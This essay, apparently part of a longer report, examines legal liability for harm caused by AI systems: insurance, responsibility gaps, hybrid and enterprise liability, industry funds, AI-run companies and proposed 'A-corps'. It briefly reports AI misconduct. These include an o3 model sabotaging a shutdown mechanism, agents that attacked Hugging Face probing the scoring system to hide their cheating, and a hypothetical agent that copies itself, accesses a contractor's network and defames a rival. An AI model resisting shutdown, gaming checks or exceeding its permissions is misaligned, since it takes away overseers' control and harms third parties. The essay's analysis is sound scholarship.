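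Specialist AI insurance is also available. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025.

Insurers are cautious partly because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 0.5% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the failures are independent, it can expect about five claims a year, or $5 million. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and a faulty update would hit them all at once, the average is still $5 million a year, but the insurer faces a 0.5% chance of owing $1 billion. It would need far more capital to survive that year, so it would have to raise premiums or limit what it pays. An uninsured developer that was strictly liable for the same event might go bankrupt before compensating most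 of the victims.

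## Proposals to make the human-machine pair, or the machine, liable

The bills before Congress are based on the assumption that some person or company ought to pay when an AI system causes harm. Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that there is always a suitable person or company. They have proposed holding people and software liable together, or giving the software its own money to pay with. The case for such proposals depends partly on whether responsibility gaps exist.

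### The dispute over responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a 2004 article about machines that learn. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, so they must be able to predict and influence its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, in ways that its maker and operator cannot predict.
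3. They therefore lack control, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible for the harm it causes.
4. The machine is not responsible either, so nobody is.

Critics deny that responsibility requires this much foresight. Deborah Johnson, for example, argued in 2015 that any gap would come from human choices about how to build and use machines, not from the technology. A common form of the reply is:

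1. People are responsible for risks they knowingly take, even if they cannot predict the exact result.
2. Someone who gives a learning machine a goal knows that it may choose harmful means.
3. That person could restrict the machine, supervise it or do without it.
4. If they go ahead, they are responsible for harm of the kind they risked.

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to raise her sales, and it publishes false statements about a rival. Matthias's argument excuses her because she could not know that it would do this. But that argument sets a very high standard of knowledge for blame. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is to blame when it bites a child, even though they could not predict which child. If the owner let the agent publish anything at all, the critics are right that she is to blame.

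Suppose instead that she chose a well-tested agent, told it to make only true claims and read every post for two months before letting it publish by itself. In the third month, it invents a story about food poisoning at the rival's shop. She took a reasonable risk, and people do not usually blame a careful driver for a crash that care could not have prevented. She should correct the story and perhaps pay for the damage, but it is hard to say what she did wrong. Matthias's gap therefore remains, but only as a gap in blame for harm that careful people fail to prevent, and strict or vicarious liability could still cover that harm.

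The critics' argument also does not determine how much the developer, the deployer and the shop owner should each pay, since all three knew that the agent might misbehave and so accepted the risk. Sometimes the person who accepted the risk is no longer there. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, cites researchers at Google DeepMind on "orphan AI", a system whose principal has disappeared. Brensing, who advocates legal personhood for AI, also argues that human responsibility becomes a formality once people no longer make the decisions. But a victim can still be compensated if the person who is formally responsible has money.

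### Three rules for three kinds of gap

Legal scholars Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, accept that current law leaves gaps but think the gaps differ too much for one rule to fill them. They propose three rules, and which one applies depends on how people and software work together.

| Situation | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Software carries out a delegated task by itself | A trading computer loses an investor's money | The user |
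| People and software work so closely that nobody can separate their contributions | Journalists and their software accuse an innocent person | The people and companies behind the hybrid, in shares |
| Many systems affect each other without human involvement | Trading programs deepen a market crash | A fund paid for by the industry |

The trading computer was a real system called K1. Samathur Li, a Hong Kong businessman, sued an investment broker for $23 million over K1's performance after losing more than $20 million on a single day in February 2018. Beckers and Teubner would apply vicarious liability. The broker would be liable if it had delegated its duties to K1, K1's decision fell short of those duties, and the decision caused the loss. This would hold even if no programmer could have foreseen or explained the decision. Courts would have to give K1 a limited legal capacity, enough to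 perform or breach the broker's obligations, but K1 would not owe anything itself.

They prefer this to strict liability, which would make the broker pay for any loss, even if K1 had traded sensibly. Under their approach, however, a court would have to decide what a sensible trade was. They call K1's order unlawful without explaining what a careful trader would have done. The loss alone doesn't show carelessness, because careful human fund managers also lose money.

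Under this rule only the user is liable, although the injured party can still claim against a manufacturer for a defective product. PocketOS, for example, could have to pay the car rental businesses for what its coding agent did, even if the companies that supplied the agent and stored the data could have prevented the loss more easily. Beckers and Teubner answer that users accept the risk when they delegate a task. The critics replied to Matthias in much the same way, and both replies have the same weakness, because suppliers accept risks too.

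### The journalists and their software

Beckers and Teubner base their example of a hybrid on the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies that an international group of journalists reported on in 2016. Software helped the journalists label, sort and select the documents. In Beckers and Teubner's fictitious version, the investigation accuses people or companies that have done nothing wrong, even though the software works as its designers intended and the journalists check its results carefully. The accusation results from many rounds of selecting and reading, and no single step is wrongful.

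They would treat the journalists and the software as one collective actor if three things are true:

- Their activities were so intertwined that a court cannot attribute the unlawful decision to either.
- The court cannot trace the damage to anyone's individual actions.
- The victim can prove that the joint decision caused the damage.

Working with software is therefore not enough to create a hybrid. If the records show that the program failed to show the reporter a document that would have cleared the victim, the error came from the program and the rule for delegated tasks may apply, but if the reporter saw the document and ignored it, the reporter was careless. An earlier article in German, *Mensch-Algorithmus-Hybride als Quasi-Organisationen* (Beckers and Teubner, 2022), compares hybrids to organisations, which can also reach decisions that no individual member made.

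A human-machine hybrid has no money of its own, so the people and companies behind it have to pay. Beckers and Teubner call this enterprise or network liability. The victim sues whoever is at the centre of the network, usually the software's producer, though in journalism it may be the news organisation that controls the work. That company pays and then recovers money from the others, who can include programmers, sellers and journalists, according to how much each benefited from the hybrid and controlled it.

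Suppose the producer pays the victim €100,000. A court decides that the news organisation's share is 60%, the producer's 30% and a software seller's 10%. The producer recovers €60,000 from the news organisation and €10,000 from the software seller, and bears the remaining €30,000. If the news organisation is bankrupt, the producer may have to bear €90,000, but the victim has already been paid.

The shares could be hard to set because a party's benefit and control may differ. The proposal does not include a formula for combining them, so if the news organisation received 80% of the benefit but had only 40% of the control, a court could justify any share between those figures.

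Enterprise liability also makes people pay even when they did their jobs properly. In defamation law, this may remove a valuable protection. In the United States, a private person who sues over a false report on a matter of public concern must prove that the publisher was at least negligent, because newspapers that had to pay for every honest mistake would publish less. Under enterprise liability, a careful newspaper could owe €60,000 for a mistake it made with software, although it would owe nothing if it had made the mistake without software.

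### Whether shared liability weakens care

Another objection is that people take less care when others share the cost of their mistakes. Suppose an extra check costs the news organisation €8,000 and reduces the expected damages from false accusations by €10,000. If the organisation bears all the damages, the check saves it a net €2,000. If it bears only 60%, the check saves it €6,000 in damages, so it loses €2,000 by checking.

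In theory, negligence law prevents this, because a court could make the news organisation pay for the whole loss if it omitted a worthwhile check. But enterprise liability is meant for cases in which nobody can trace the cause, and a missing check is hardest to prove in those cases. The proposal could even discourage users from keeping good records, because a user might owe the full €100,000 if a log traced the error to the software, but only €60,000 without the log.

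Making one company pay first helps to some extent, because a producer that expects to pay the victim has a reason to require its customers to keep records and check results. It can write those duties into its contracts, though this would work less well for free software that anyone can download.

Courts sometimes make several people pay because they cannot identify the right one. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions a Brazilian case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was a child's father, and neither would admit to being the father. The judge ordered both to pay child support, which was fair to the child but made one man pay for his brother's child. In the Panama Papers example, better evidence would not reveal a single guilty party, so the case for sharing the cost is stronger.

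### A fund for interacting systems

In May 2010 American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. US authorities later prosecuted a trader, Navinder Sarao, for placing false orders to mislead other traders' programs. Beckers and Teubner think most of the damage came from the programs themselves, which were so alike that they reinforced each other's selling. They argue that searching for one responsible program would be futile and that no human could have intervened in time.

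They propose a fund to compensate the victims of such events, modelled on the US Superfund for cleaning up toxic waste. Companies that make or use trading programs would pay a small fee based on their market share. The financial regulator would run the fund and could order changes to prevent another crash, such as slowing automated trading.

The fund would pay only if the interacting programs had broken a law or a trading rule, since investors should bear ordinary market losses. This condition would probably exclude customers who paid high prices like those in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. The fee also gives firms little incentive to be careful, because a careful firm pays as much as a careless one of the same size.

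Beckers and Teubner would use the fund for a swarm of AI agents only when their other rules leave no human or organisation to hold liable. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could not use the fund to pass the cost to the rest of the industry.

### A slave's fund

Other proposals would give an individual AI system its own money. Lawyers often compare them to an arrangement in ancient Rome, where the law treated enslaved people as property. A slave could not own anything, but a master could let him manage a fund, called a peculium, and trade with it. Merchants who dealt with the slave could sue the master, but normally only for up to the value of the fund minus what the slave owed the master.

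Suppose a slave's fund is worth 10,000 sesterces and he owes his master 2,000. He buys wine on credit for 15,000 and loses it in a shipwreck. The merchant can recover 8,000 from the master and loses the other 7,000. If the master had ordered the purchase, he would owe the full 15,000. The arrangement let masters profit from a slave's trading without risking everything they owned.

The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital peculium" for robots and software. An owner might set aside €10,000 for an AI agent that buys stock for a shop, and suppliers could look up the amount before selling to it on credit. This works fairly well for suppliers, who can ask for payment in advance if the fund looks too small.

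The shop's defamed rival never had that choice. Roman law did not limit the master's liability to such victims to the peculium. If a slave stole or damaged something, the master had to pay in full or hand the slave over to the victim. Handing over a program would be worth little, because the owner could keep a copy. The Roman comparison therefore supports capping liability for an AI agent's contracts much better than capping liability for the harm it does to strangers.

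### A company without human members

The money in a peculium still belonged to the master, whereas a company owns its money itself. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has described how software could control a company with no human members. A founder registers a limited liability company, a common American business form, and writes an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then transfers the program to the company and leaves, so the program controls a legal person without becoming one.

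According to Brensing, the idea depends on American statutes not explicitly requiring human agency to form such a company. It may not work everywhere, because under a model statute that many states have adopted, a company must normally be wound up after 90 consecutive days without members.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued that companies run by algorithms would be useful mainly for crime and called for a ban. He also worried that they would register wherever regulation was weakest. A victim could sue Bayern's company, but once its money was gone, there would be no owner to pursue or director to question. The founder might still be liable for setting up the company carelessly, if the victim could find the founder.

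Brensing tries to meet these objections by using two companies. The AI system would run an operating company with a fixed purpose, inside a holding company that people control and that bears the ultimate liability. He reports that a pilot with limited companies in the European Union is in development. The arrangement would give the victim someone to sue, but if the holding company's liability is limited too, the victim could normally recover only what the two companies own.

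### Finding and sanctioning the right AI agent

A court must know which AI agent caused the harm before it can take that agent's money. Arbel and colleagues illustrate how hard this can be to establish with a story set in 2030. A man asks an AI agent to speed up his home internet. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheaper models to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheaper models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

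One proposal distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to a human, so that a court can ask whether that person was careless. "Thick" identification groups AI systems into lasting units that pursue the same goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. The grouping matters because punishing one copy would not deter another copy that does not care what happens to the first.

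One proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owners, and each action on its behalf would need a digital signature that others could check. The AI agent in charge would hold the master key and could give other agents narrower permissions, such as a right to spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with valid permission would count as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent had acted outside its role.

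Such permissions might have saved PocketOS's database, but Railway could have limited its tokens without a new kind of legal person.

More controversially, Arbel and colleagues claim that courts could deter the AI systems directly. Kolt argued that fines mean nothing to an AI agent. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent needs money and computing power to reach its goal, so it has a reason to avoid losing them, whether or not it can feel anything. They expect the agents in charge of an A-corp to give broad powers only to other agents that share their goals, because an A-corp that chose badly would waste its money and close.

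This is plausible for an agent that plans well and understands the law, but a penalty can also teach it to avoid detection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected to fail if the scoring system detected their cheating, so they investigated the scoring instead of stopping.

It is also uncertain what an AI agent would regard as a loss. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed and they would never run again. This suggests a model may care less about losing one copy when others remain. An A-corp would address this by holding the money for all the copies it contains, but a copy with another source of money or computing power would have less to fear from losing that money.

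### Too little money and no one to blame

A-corps would normally have limited liability, so their owners could lose what they had invested but not their other property. If an A-corp with $5,000 caused a $200,000 loss, the victim would recover 2.5% of it. Arbel and colleagues point out that owners would remain liable for their own negligence and developers for carelessly creating a harmful system. Courts can also make owners pay a company's debts ("piercing the veil"), for example when the owners have used the company to commit fraud or left it with far too little money.

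American courts are often reluctant to pierce the corporate veil, which means holding a company's owners personally liable for its debts. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a taxi had seriously injured a pedestrian. Its owner allegedly ran ten companies with two taxis each, and each taxi carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. New York's highest court held that this was not enough by itself to make him personally liable. A business with a thousand AI agents could similarly put each one in its own company. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding so many companies to discourage this, and would let courts pierce the veil more readily. They would also consider unlimited liability if experience shows that owners pay too little.

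Compulsory insurance would protect strangers better, since even a poor A-corp could then pay a large claim. But legislators could require the user or the developer to buy the same policy without creating a new legal person. Britain's insurance scheme for automated vehicles already works roughly like this.

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to AI scientists on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) objected to legal personhood for machines. He called machines tools, not persons, and warned that personhood risks "obscuring human responsibility" and leaving victims to confront "a faceless entity" (English wording as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). Blame would then fall on the machine instead of the people who built it and profit from it, which is the reverse of the moral crumple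 zone.

His warning applies most clearly to Bayern's company, which has no human members. It is less fair to the A-corp, because the registry would make the human owners easier to find than they often are now. But finding them does not help much if the law lets them keep their money. Arbel and colleagues observe that ordinary corporations also once shocked lawyers, and survived because they were useful and governable. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because people also commonly use ordinary corporations to avoid paying debts.

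Legislators have so far sided with the sceptics. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". By 2020 it had decided that legal personality was unnecessary, reasoning that harm from an AI system nearly always results from someone building, using or interfering with it. Utah, which lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions, passed a law in 2024 barring its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.
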